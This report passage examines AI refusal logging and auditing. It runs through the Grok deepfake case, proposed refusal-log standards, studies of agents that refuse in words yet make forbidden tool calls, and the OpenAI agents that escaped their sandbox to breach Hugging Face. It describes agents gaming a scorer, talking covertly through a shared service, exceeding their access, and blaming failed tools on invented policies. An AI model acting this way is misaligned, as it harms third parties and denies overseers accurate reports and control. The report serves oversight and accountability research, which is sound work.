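AI Forensics, another nonprofit, analysed more than 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January. Over half contained people in minimal clothing, and 2 percent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. By 13 and 14 January, the share with minimal clothing had fallen to nearly 10 percent. The fall could be due to better filters, the restriction to paying users, or users becoming more careful once regulators were watching.

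None of these samples contains a refusal. The same 4.6 million images could have got through a filter that refused ten million other requests or one that refused none. The samples therefore show that Grok's safeguards failed on a huge scale, but not how often they worked or whether xAI's changes in January made them refuse more.

### What investigators could check

xAI's lawyers told the Amsterdam District Court that the company had filters that rejected certain kinds of request, especially for child sexual abuse material, according to Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*. They also said that xAI had tightened its safeguards in January, that it could not stop all abuse, and that the court should not penalise it for the actions of malicious users, as Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing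 images* (2026) reported.

Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that works against online sexual abuse, sued because it thought regulators were moving too slowly, according to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026). It produced screenshots in which Grok still turned a photo of a real person into a sexualised image after the supposed improvements. On 26 March 2026 the court held that X and xAI had failed to show that their measures worked. It prohibited Grok from undressing people who live in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, for violations. Offlimits (2026) considers the ban effectively worldwide, because Grok does not check where the people in a photo live.

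The court could rule without seeing a refusal log because it expected the companies to prove their claims, and a few tests that got past the filter were enough to cast doubt on those claims. Tests are much weaker evidence that a filter works than that it fails. If a tester sends 300 prohibited requests and the system refuses them all, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent (roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). At a million such requests a day, that would allow up to about 10,000 harmful images daily. The result also applies only to similar requests, and a test in March cannot show what the filter refused in January.

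The Canadian commissioner asked the companies how many harmful images Grok had made. X Corp., which runs the social network, answered that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. This was a count of removals, so it isn't comparable with the worldwide estimates. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a breakdown for the standalone service. The commissioner took no position on the exact number of images, but found in June that the companies had not obtained valid consent from the people depicted and had not demonstrated that their new safeguards were effective. Both companies disagreed.

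The commissioner recommended that xAI suspend Grok Imagine until it could show that its safeguards would prevent sexualised deepfakes. xAI refused but promised quarterly reports and independent audits that would include evidence of effectiveness, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. The commissioner cannot force the company to do more and has asked for the power to issue orders and fines.

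The companies' own risk assessments were little help. xAI finished its privacy assessment of Grok Imagine in March 2026, eight months after the launch, according to Mondaq. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The European Commission is investigating, and Vergnolle still treated the outcome as open in early December 2026. The EU has banned AI systems that undress people without their consent, effective 2 December, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*.

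Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an inquiry into X in January and can fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In an October update, Ofcom (2026) said it had used its formal powers to gather extensive information but had not yet decided whether X had broken the law. Gaps in the law kept it from investigating images made within the standalone Grok service, although xAI, now called SpaceXAI, restricted that service after Ofcom contacted it. Reuters had found Grok still producing sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

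### A log entry for every request

Kamimura (2026) argues in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* that outsiders could not verify whether Grok's refusals had occurred, and proposes a standard set of log entries for systems that generate content. The software writes one entry when a request arrives and another when it has dealt with it. Every entry must include its type, a unique identifier, the time and the name of the system that wrote it.

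| Entry | What it records | Further required fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATTEMPT | A request arrived | Hash of the prompt; type of input, such as text or image | Model; policy; session; disguised user identity; hashes of uploaded images |
| DENY | The system refused | Identifier of the ATTEMPT | Risk category; score; reason; whether a person was involved |
| GENERATE | The system produced content | Identifier of the ATTEMPT | Hash of the output |
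| ERROR | The system failed | Identifier of the ATTEMPT | Error code; description |

The software must write the ATTEMPT before any safety check begins. If it wrote the entry afterwards, a company could recognise a request as harmful, answer it anyway and leave it out of the log. If the ATTEMPT were already logged, the log would show that its outcome was missing. But the company's own system supplies the timestamps, so the log alone cannot prove that the software followed this order.

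The separate ERROR entry distinguishes faults from safeguards, which many existing logs do poorly. However, DENY covers both a model's refusal and a filter's block, and no field records which one occurred. There is no standard field for the threshold, and the fields for the model and policy are optional. Companies may add their own fields, but a log with only the required ones would not show which rule led to a refusal. Nian and colleagues describe this missing-field problem.

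### Signed statements and receipts

Outsiders can trust a log kept on the company's servers only as much as they trust the company. Kamimura therefore builds on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), an architecture for registering signed statements with an outside service. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published it in June 2026 as RFC 9943. The SCITT working group concentrates on software supply chains and firmware, but the architecture can also be used for other kinds of statements.

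The company's system signs each entry and sends it to a transparency service, which adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt as proof that the entry is in the log. To prove that it logged a particular refusal, the company shows an auditor the signed ATTEMPT, the signed DENY and both receipts, and the auditor checks that the identifiers match.

These services typically arrange hashes in a Merkle tree, whereas hash chaining links entries in a line. The service hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value remains, called the root. To prove that one entry is among eight, the service supplies only three other hashes, which the auditor uses with the entry's own hash to recompute the root. For a million entries, it would need about 20. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) also describes a consistency proof, which shows that today's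 log extends yesterday's without removing or changing anything.

A dishonest service could show different logs to different people. Auditors can detect this by comparing the signed roots they have received, and a company can register its entries with several services. Receipts would not reveal that a company and a service were working together to deceive auditors.

Kamimura recommends registering entries but does not require it, and accepts daily batches for basic use. Daily batches give a company up to a day to remove entries before any outsider has seen them. For the most demanding uses, Kamimura suggests registering within seconds, which would leave much less time to remove entries.

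### The completeness check

Each registered ATTEMPT must have exactly one outcome. The totals should therefore satisfy

ATTEMPT = DENY + GENERATE + ERROR

Suppose an image service logs 10,000 attempts in a day, along with 9,400 GENERATE entries, 480 DENY entries and 95 ERROR entries. The outcomes add up to 9,975, so 25 attempts have no recorded outcome.

An auditor would look up those 25 by their identifiers. If 20 of them arrived in the last few seconds of the day, the system was probably still working on them. Some may be waiting for human review, and Kamimura advises companies to document how long outcomes can take. If the other five had arrived that morning and were not under review, the company would have to explain them. The software might have crashed before recording an outcome, or the service might have made five images and concealed them.

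The auditor has to match every outcome to its attempt, because comparing the totals can miss violations. If 25 attempts had no outcome and 25 others had two each, the log would hold 10,000 outcomes for 10,000 attempts, and the totals would agree even though 50 attempts broke the rule. The transparency service does not do this matching, because Kamimura leaves it to auditors.

A company can also mislead an auditor who does match every entry. In the following invented cases, the number of unexplained attempts never changes.

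| What the company does | ATTEMPT | GENERATE | DENY | ERROR | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs everything correctly, apart from the 25 | 10,000 | 9,400 | 480 | 95 | 25 |
| Answers 200 more requests without logging them | 10,000 | 9,400 | 480 | 95 | 25 |
| Deletes 100 attempts along with their GENERATE entries | 9,900 | 9,300 | 480 | 95 | 25 |
| Labels 100 denials as errors | 10,000 | 9,400 | 380 | 195 | 25 |
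| Labels 100 generated images as denials | 10,000 | 9,300 | 580 | 95 | 25 |

Unlogged requests would have been an obvious problem with Grok. The check would have passed even if xAI had kept a flawless log for the @Grok account and none for the standalone app. An auditor therefore needs to know every way a request can reach the model.

A company can hide an attempt by deleting it together with its outcome, but only before registration, because the service's own log contains both entries afterwards. Kamimura acknowledges that the completeness rule alone cannot detect such a deletion, and that an auditor needs an outside commitment to the full set of entries, such as the service's log or a batch with a fixed count.

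False labels are harder to detect because the signatures and receipts remain valid. A company facing complaints about excessive blocking could record some denials as errors, and one facing an inquiry like Ofcom's could record crashes as denials to make its filter look active. In the example, the error rate would roughly double from 0.95 to 1.95 percent, which might prompt questions but would not prove that the labels were false.

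A user could expose the last deception in the table by presenting the image she received, hashing her prompt to find the matching ATTEMPT, and showing that the log recorded its outcome as DENY. But someone who has made an illegal image has good reason to keep quiet, and the person depicted usually does not know the prompt.

### What a hashed prompt hides

The draft requires a hash of the prompt and forbids storing the original, because a log of the original requests could become a collection of abusive text and photographs. VeritasChain Standards Organization's *Why AI Systems Need a "Flight Recorder" for Content They Refuse to Generate* explains how a regulator could still use the log. After receiving a complaint, the regulator hashes the prompt and asks the company whether it has a DENY entry with that hash. The company can prove that the entry exists without seeing the complaint. However,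 the regulator needs the exact text of the prompt, since changing even a comma changes the hash.

The hash cannot show whether a refusal was right. Suppose the log holds two DENY entries in the category for non-consensual intimate images, both with a score of 0.94. One user wanted to undress a photo of a colleague. The other was a nurse who needed a diagram for a leaflet on breast self-examination. Only the first refusal was justified, but an auditor would see no difference between the entries except their identifiers, times and hashes. Kamimura accepts this limit, writing that the record establishes that the system claimed to refuse a request, and when, but not that the refusal was correct.

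The same limit applies to requests that the system should have refused. The harm came from requests that Grok answered, and each would have produced a valid ATTEMPT and GENERATE, so the completeness check could have passed throughout the scandal. Regulators could still have used the log to compare refusal rates before and after the restrictions of 14 January. If denials had risen from 1 percent of attempts to 30 percent, xAI would have had evidence that its system was refusing more, but checking whether it was refusing the right requests would have required the prompts and images.

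Hashing also gives prompts only limited privacy. Anyone with access to the log can hash likely prompts and look for matches, and short, common prompts are easy to guess. Kamimura suggests controlling access, limiting how fast people can search, and deleting entries after a set time. To let auditors judge refusals, a company could keep the original prompts for a short period in a separate, restricted store. Auditors could then check the text against the hashes to see whether anyone had altered it. It is unclear whether the draft's ban on storing prompts applies only to the log or also to a separate store.

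### The standing of the proposal

The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that expires after six months unless its author renews it. Version 04 is dated 24 October 2026 and expires on 27 April 2027. It is an individual submission that the IETF has not endorsed. Kamimura represents the VeritasChain Standards Organization, which promotes its own related specification, and knows of no outside implementation of the draft or that specification. The organisation has published a proof of concept, but nobody has assessed it against the draft. No regulator, court or auditor has accepted a package of these records in any proceeding.

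Kamimura has toned down the draft's claims. An earlier version stated that writing the ATTEMPT first "prevents" selective logging, but version 04 claims only that an auditor can detect a registered attempt without an outcome. The organisation's promotional article makes stronger claims and is less reliable. It dates the first reports of the scandal to 15 and 16 January, more than two weeks after xAI says it began investigating. It also claims, without a source, that Ofcom admitted having to trust the data X provides. But Ofcom has used its formal powers in the Grok inquiry and plans to check X's figures on hate and terror content against its own tests. These errors do not affect the log format, but they are a reason to judge the proposal by the draft rather than the article.

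### Hardware attestation and inspection

Kamimura points to other tools, including remote attestation, for requests that never enter the log. In a typical design, secure hardware in a server hashes the software and signs the result. An outsider compares this hash with that of a version auditors have examined. xAI could use the method to show that a server was running software designed to write an ATTEMPT before every safety check. It would not show that every request went to that server, and it would not detect a bug in the approved software. Kamimura warns that attestation does not by itself establish that the log is complete.

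An inspector with legal powers can compare the log with other records, such as bills, network traffic and processor workload, that give some indication of how many images a service made. If the service in the example had charged customers for 9,600 images but logged only 9,400 GENERATE entries, the inspector would know to look for the other 200. If the company has kept the prompts, the inspector may also be able to read them and judge whether individual refusals were right.

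But inspection is slow, and the law limits what regulators can examine or order. Ofcom had reached no decision after nine months and could not investigate images made within the standalone app. The Canadian commissioner could not make xAI suspend its tool. Inspectors also depend on what the company chose to record. If xAI had registered its log entries with an outside service in December, it could not have changed the totals unnoticed once the inquiries began. The independent audits that xAI promised in Canada would be a practical place to test such records, but its commitments, as BetaKit describes them, do not mention a refusal log.

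## Agents that refuse in words and act anyway

The log format proposed after the Grok scandal records one outcome for each request: the system refused, produced content or failed. That works for an image generator, where a refusal normally means that no image exists. But an AI agent can also run commands, query databases and send messages. It can write that it declines a request and still carry it out in the same session. A log of its words would then correctly record the refusal but omit the action.

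A chat transcript holds only the messages between the user and the agent, while an action log records each tool call, with the tool's name, the values the agent passed to it, the tool's response and the time.

### One deletion in two records

Suppose a contractor asks a company's agent to delete the customer table from a database. The company allows deletions only with a manager's approval, which the contractor does not have.

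| Time | Chat transcript | Action log |
|---|---|---|
| 10:15:02 | The contractor asks for the deletion | Request received, session 41 |
| 10:15:06 | The agent declines because no manager has approved it | No entry |
| 10:15:09 | No entry | Row count on `customers`; permission check: allowed; response: 48,210 |
| 10:15:14 | No entry | `DROP TABLE customers`; permission check: allowed; response: success |
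| 10:15:16 | The agent suggests asking a manager | Session closed |

The transcript shows the contractor asking for the deletion, the agent citing the rule against it, and what the agent told her. Anyone who read only the transcript would count this as a successful refusal. The action log shows that the agent sent the deletion command, the permission check let it through, and the database reported success. On its own, the log could pass for a record of routine maintenance, because it does not include the missing approval. Only the two records together show that the permission check should have blocked the command but did not.

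A slightly different action log would lead to a different finding. If the permission check had blocked the command, the table would have survived because of the check, not the agent's refusal. If the database had timed out, someone would have to look in the database to see whether the table was gone. If the log contained no deletion command, the agent might still have deleted the table through its own Python code, and a log that recorded only "Python code run" would not show the deletion.

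### Experiments on refusals and tool calls

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, gave seven language models tools for reading files, writing files and running Python code, with up to ten turns per task. Two of the four tasks were ethical dilemmas, such as changing a patient's place on a waiting list to save a child. The third was to delete a patient's record "just for fun", and the fourth was a harmless calculation. In one version, the models made a brief plan and started work. In the other, they first reflected on the ethics of the request.

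The published tables cover only the version without reflection. On the malicious task, six of the seven models refused in words, but four of those six (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) also used their tools. In one published example, the model called the deletion unethical and illegal, read the patient database several times, and then ran code meant to remove the record.

These results show that the failure happens, but not how often. Each model attempted the malicious task once in this version, and any tool call counted as a violation, so the four models counted could have tried to delete the record or only opened the file. Yu and colleagues do not state the total number of runs, but one for every combination of model, task and version would make 56. They describe the study as a pilot that relied on deterministic replay and did not measure how behaviour varies when the same test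 is repeated.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found the same mismatch in newer models in a much larger experiment. They gave six models mock tools in six regulated fields, including finance and law, and analysed 17,420 runs. Most of the harmful scenarios used a jailbreak, wording meant to get around a model's safety training. The researchers counted the runs in which the model attempted at least one forbidden tool call but refused in its final message.

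Even when the instructions told models to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool, they refused in words but attempted a forbidden call in 219 runs, about 5 percent of the harmful scenarios. When the instructions encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79 percent. The equivalent figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7 percent. These rates include some false alarms. On legitimate requests, the scoring rules wrongly flagged a forbidden call in 3.8 percent of runs overall, and in 14.2 percent for DeepSeek V3.2.

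The refusals in this experiment came after the tool calls, whereas Yu and colleagues describe models that refused first. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested open-weight models (which anyone can download) with plain harmful requests and also found some that refused only after issuing a retrieval call. The order affects how much a refusal protects people. An agent that reads patient records and then declines to reveal them still keeps them from the user, but if it declines after deleting a table, the refusal is too late to protect anyone.

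An agent's message can make it look more careful than it was. In some of the GPT-5.2 runs, the agent wrote "[REDACTED]" in place of sensitive details in its text but put the real values, such as social security numbers, in the tool call.

A model's refusals in ordinary chat are a poor forecast of what it will do with tools, so a company cannot rely on them in place of testing actions. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on matched versions of each request, with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10 and 52 percent led to an unsafe tool call in the matched run. These were separate sessions, so the result does not show models contradicting themselves.

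A low rate of unsafe calls can also be misleading. Command R 7B had the lowest rate of the five models partly because it tended not to use tools at all. It used a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) offers a partial explanation, based on experiments inside three open-weight models. The models still contained information about whether an action was unsafe when they selected one. But changes to their internal state that reliably pushed their stated judgement towards "block" had much less effect on their preference for acting. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues found that restoring an internal signal associated with refusal prevented only a minority of unsafe calls in most of their models. A log entry that records an agent's judgement as "block" is therefore weak evidence that the agent did not take the action.

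### Refusals as a liability shield

Yu and colleagues argue that this mismatch could help companies avoid responsibility. Audits often rely on transcripts and refusal rates, so a company could use its agent's refusals as a "liability shield", citing them as evidence of due diligence while the agent continued to do harm. In the deletion example, the company could produce the transcript, claim that its safeguard had worked, and suggest that a database fault had destroyed the table. A customer without the action log would struggle to disprove this.

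Yu and colleagues cite no case in which a company has used this defence, so the claim is a warning about incentives. A written refusal could also hurt the company, because it indicates that the agent had identified the request as prohibited, much as the Raine family's lawyers say OpenAI's flags identified danger. But the other side can make that argument only if it obtains the records of both the refusal and the action.

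The same three researchers had argued in *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough* (2026) that evaluators should assess what an agent does as well as what it writes. In the newer paper they propose a separate program that compares each tool call with the agent's earlier statements and stops calls that contradict them. They replayed their recorded failures through a simulated version, which flagged every unsafe call before it ran. This is weak support because the simulation reused detection code from the program that had scored the original runs. The test set also had only one harmless task, too few to measure false alarms.

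### Faults that agents describe as policy

An agent can also report a refusal when a tool has actually failed. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, sent four models routine business requests and made their tools fail silently, returning a success code with empty or broken data. Under neutral instructions, the models blamed a nonexistent policy or restriction in only one of 396 valid answers. After Singh added an instruction to prioritise privacy and data security, they did so in 15 of 380, or about 4 percent. In one case, the agent said it could not access a patient's allergy history because of privacy and security protocols.

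The added instruction also told the models not to share confidential information, so in some of these answers they may have applied a real rule too broadly instead of inventing one, though they still concealed a broken tool. A more common mistake was to treat the missing data as a real result, for example by telling the user that no profile existed. This happened in 57 percent of the answers under neutral instructions.

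A reviewer can detect both mistakes if the log records the tool's response next to the agent's answer. Singh suggests automatically flagging sessions in which a tool returned nothing usable and the agent cited privacy or policy. In the neutral test, this method raised no false alarms, but it missed the one real case because the agent cited the limits of its functions instead.

### Whether companies can record actions

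Nian and colleagues present three kinds of evidence about the state of agent records and the overhead of improving them. All of it comes from tools they developed.

Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source agent projects with Agent Audit, a program that examines source code without running it. It reported 617 security findings, rating 269 of them critical but placing only 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64 percent of the findings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The scan did not measure logging directly, so it is better evidence of poor security than of missing logs. The researchers argue, plausibly, that insecure systems are unlikely to produce trustworthy records, but a tool can accept a dangerous command and still log it accurately.

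The second is a test of Aegis, a program that inspects each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Aegis saves the tool's name, the full values passed to it, the output, the time and the decision in a signed, hash-chained log. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 percent of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. An agent that made 100 calls would lose about a second in total, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond once. This is good evidence that companies can record actions without slowing their agents noticeably, although a call held for human review would take much longer.

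The evidence that Aegis stops dangerous calls is more limited. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers selected and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. With so few attacks, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6 percent, even for similar attacks. Its log identifies the immediate agent and session, but not always the person or other agent that started the task.

The third kind of evidence concerns text separated from its log, such as a report that several agents wrote together. The method subtly biases each agent's word choice according to a secret key, so an auditor who has the keys can estimate which agent wrote each passage. In tests with four to six agents, it identified the right agent for 82 to 87 percent of tokens (words or parts of words). In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, attribution at the level of whole agents was only 21 to 24 percent,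 compared with 0 to 4 percent for other methods.

That would be a poor basis for blaming anyone. The method also works only if a company has set it up in advance, and it traces only text. If the log in the customer-table example disappeared, the method might help identify which agent wrote the refusal, but not which agent deleted the table. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully audited any deployed system.

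### The Refusal Digest

A company could also publish evidence from tests without opening its everyday logs. *Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026) proposes a Refusal Digest, a signed file that records one round of test attacks on a system that controls what agents may do. It is an Internet-Draft dated 21 July 2026 and, like Kamimura's, an individual submission. The digest mainly records blocks by filters, not refusals by a model.

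For each attack, the digest describes what the tester attempted, the safeguard that should have stopped it, and the exact error message. It also includes the complete log of the attempt and a list of forbidden events, which would have appeared in the log if the attack had succeeded. In a test that tried to delete the customer table without approval, "table deleted" would be on that list. Anyone with the company's public key could check that the log contained no such event and that nobody had altered the file since the company signed it. This is stronger evidence than a written refusal because it depends on the action not having happened.

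A dishonest company might try to reuse the log of an old successful test. To prevent this, each digest includes a fresh seed, which the software uses to calculate the identifiers in that round's log. A verifier repeats the calculation, so an old log presented with a new seed would not match. If an attack succeeds, the digest records an "unexpected pass" and remains valid, so a reader must check the results as well as the signature.

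The company both runs the tests and signs the results, and Sabey acknowledges that the current format doesn't tie those results to the version that customers use. The format also doesn't prevent a company from withholding a round of tests that went badly. Sabey suggests that independent testers could add their own signatures in a later version of the format.

Even an honestly prepared digest would provide little information about ordinary use. Each attack runs on a new, isolated copy of the system, while real agents work through long sessions with different tools, data and instructions. Such differences can greatly affect a model's behaviour. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, the share of GPT-5.2's runs without a forbidden call fell from 73 to 16 percent when only the instructions changed. A separate safeguard should be more consistent than a model, but the digest covers only the attacks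 that someone thought to include. It also doesn't measure how often the system blocks legitimate work, so a safeguard that often does so could still get a perfect result.

### What the Singapore Consensus asks for

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on research priorities in AI safety, has a companion report on agents that covers logs of ordinary use. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including people from AI companies, government safety institutes and universities. Its recommendations have no legal force.

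The companion report recommends that developers build logs that record an agent's inputs, its tool calls and their parameters, its outputs, and the outcomes. The logs should also include the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Developers should let users inspect what the agent did on their behalf. Deployers, the organisations that put an agent to use, should adapt the logging to their circumstances, protect the logs against tampering, and use them to raise alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the records consistent across agents and organisations.

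A log built to this list would contain both the written refusal and the deletion in the customer-table example. Recording outcomes separately from tool calls would also show whether a deletion was completed or only attempted. The model's reasoning can add an explanation that these records lack. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, Claude recognised a jailbreak and resolved to follow proper security practices. It then tried to read four passwords and keys, reasoning that the access controls would decide whether the user had permission. The action log alone would show only that the controls blocked four calls, while the reasoning suggests that the model was relying on those controls to make the decision.

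The companion report warns that a model's recorded reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its decision, so an investigator should check it against the actions. Full parameters can also include passwords and customers' personal data. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction, encryption and restricted access, but have not established which of these would preserve enough detail for an audit.

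## The Hugging Face breach and the search through old agent logs

Even a detailed action log is of little use until someone reads it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's systems held traces of related behaviour going back to April, and staff had looked into parts of it in May, June and early July. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach only after Hugging Face announced an attack by an unknown party.

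Two accounts appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines records that OpenAI supplied. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### How the agents reached Hugging Face

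The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to have no internet access, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do without them. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

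Many of the tasks were probably impossible. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of them, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other came from that group. Agents that couldn't finish a task honestly looked for ways to cheat. They all fetched software packages through the same internal service, Artifactory, and found they could use it to leave messages for one another. They also found flaws in it that gave them a route to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they used login credentials left exposed online and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to run code on its servers and copy four private code repositories.

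Wijk and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone.

The two accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents that were trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could pass tasks that many of them already considered impossible. This matters for prevention because hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop agents that were trying to learn about the scorer. Both accounts draw on transcripts that include the agents' recorded reasoning, but someone who read only one summary would not know about the other interpretation.

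### The warnings OpenAI already had

OpenAI's timeline lists several occasions on which its systems or staff picked up part of what was happening.

| Date (2026) | What the records held | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
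| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic made Artifactory unavailable | Responders found a break-in at administrator level, took the service offline and blocked some routes; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |

The alert of 27 June was the best chance to prevent the breach. The responders knew which test was responsible and that its agents were using Artifactory both to communicate and to move through the network. But OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board and its significance when Artifactory failed a week later. As in the Tumbler Ridge case, some employees had the relevant facts, but the company did not act on them. OpenAI does not explain the advice to let the run continue, so outsiders can't tell whether the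 staff followed a poor rule or misapplied a good one.

The failure of 4 July exposed a missed stop instead of hiding it. Nothing had stopped the agents, and responders discovered the break-in because the agents' traffic had overloaded Artifactory, a service that other people needed. If the agents had sent fewer messages, Artifactory might have kept running and the investigation might have started later.

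Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this history as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. That judgment relies partly on hindsight. A hacking test generates suspicious traffic by design, and the timeline includes only the alerts that turned out to matter. If the same tools raised hundreds of harmless alerts in June, dismissing a real one was a more understandable mistake than it now looks. Judging the responders fairly would require the full list of alerts and the decision made on each.

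### Matching two companies' records

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. It published a disclosure on 16 July and reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Those events showed that an autonomous system had carried out the attack but not which model powered it.

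OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Three days later, its responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with another outside service. When they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two because its attacker had taken them. Hugging Face had also seen the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account during its investigation.

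Neither company could have identified the attacker as quickly alone. OpenAI had logs of the agents' actions and reasoning, but nobody there had been searching them for Hugging Face's name. Hugging Face had records of the damage and the sequence of events. The same few identifiers appeared in both sets of records, which made it possible to match them. This is a good reason to log such details even when they seem trivial.

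The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In between, agents stole access tokens, read 956 stored secrets and took control of a machine that hosted other programs. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by the next day. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July the company found another version from the same family still running and shut it down. Staff can confirm a complete shutdown only if they have a list of everything that was running, just as an auditor of Grok's refusals would need to know every route by which a request could reach the model.

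### Six days on OpenAI's premises

Wijk and colleagues agreed on terms with OpenAI on 29 July and expected to spend two days in its offices. They spent six, over three visits between 30 July and 16 August, because the first sets of records were too incomplete to support firm conclusions.

| Visit | Records available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | At first about 80 transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries; later about 200 more transcripts and the full 1.2 million entries | Most of the message-board data arrived late on the last day |
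| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts | They covered only about 30 percent of the agents' activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in all | Most lacked small parts of an agent's activity |

OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a search finds the agents that did the most obvious damage but tends to miss those that planned or helped. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule, selecting ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board.

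The investigators then tested whether the larger set was complete. They drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their set had produced well over 95 percent of the activity on the board, and that they had a little over 90 percent of it after allowing for missing pieces of transcripts. Like the completeness check proposed for refusal logs, this method requires two separate records that should agree, in this case the message board and the transcripts. It would have missed any agent that never wrote to the board.

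The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, only an approximate start and end time for each transcript. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times within the time and computing power available, so the investigators worked out approximate ones themselves. They needed these to establish, for instance, that hundreds of agents moved to the attack soon after one posted a working method on 11 July.

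Wijk and colleagues estimated that about 7 percent of the transcripts misstated some of what an agent had run. But OpenAI's report says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

The three investigators could not read all this material in six days, since a single transcript often ran to millions of tokens. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI. The analysis came to well over a thousand pages, and they could check only some of it against the originals. They found mistakes that they had overlooked for some time and expected that others remained.

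GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They found no case where it had misled them, but they couldn't rule it out. Using another company's model would have avoided this conflict of interest, but it would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor.

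### What the investigation did not cover

OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. That period excluded the agents' first messages in May, the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July, and the week when Hugging Face was looking for its attacker and OpenAI had not yet made the connection.

The agreement listed seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of actions, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and ExploitGym's role. The investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had reached, whether OpenAI had investigated properly or whether its planned fixes would help. Nor did they study how training had produced the behaviour or whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere. Their findings are therefore good evidence about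 what the agents did, but they provide almost no independent evidence about why nobody stopped them, so the public has only OpenAI's account of that.

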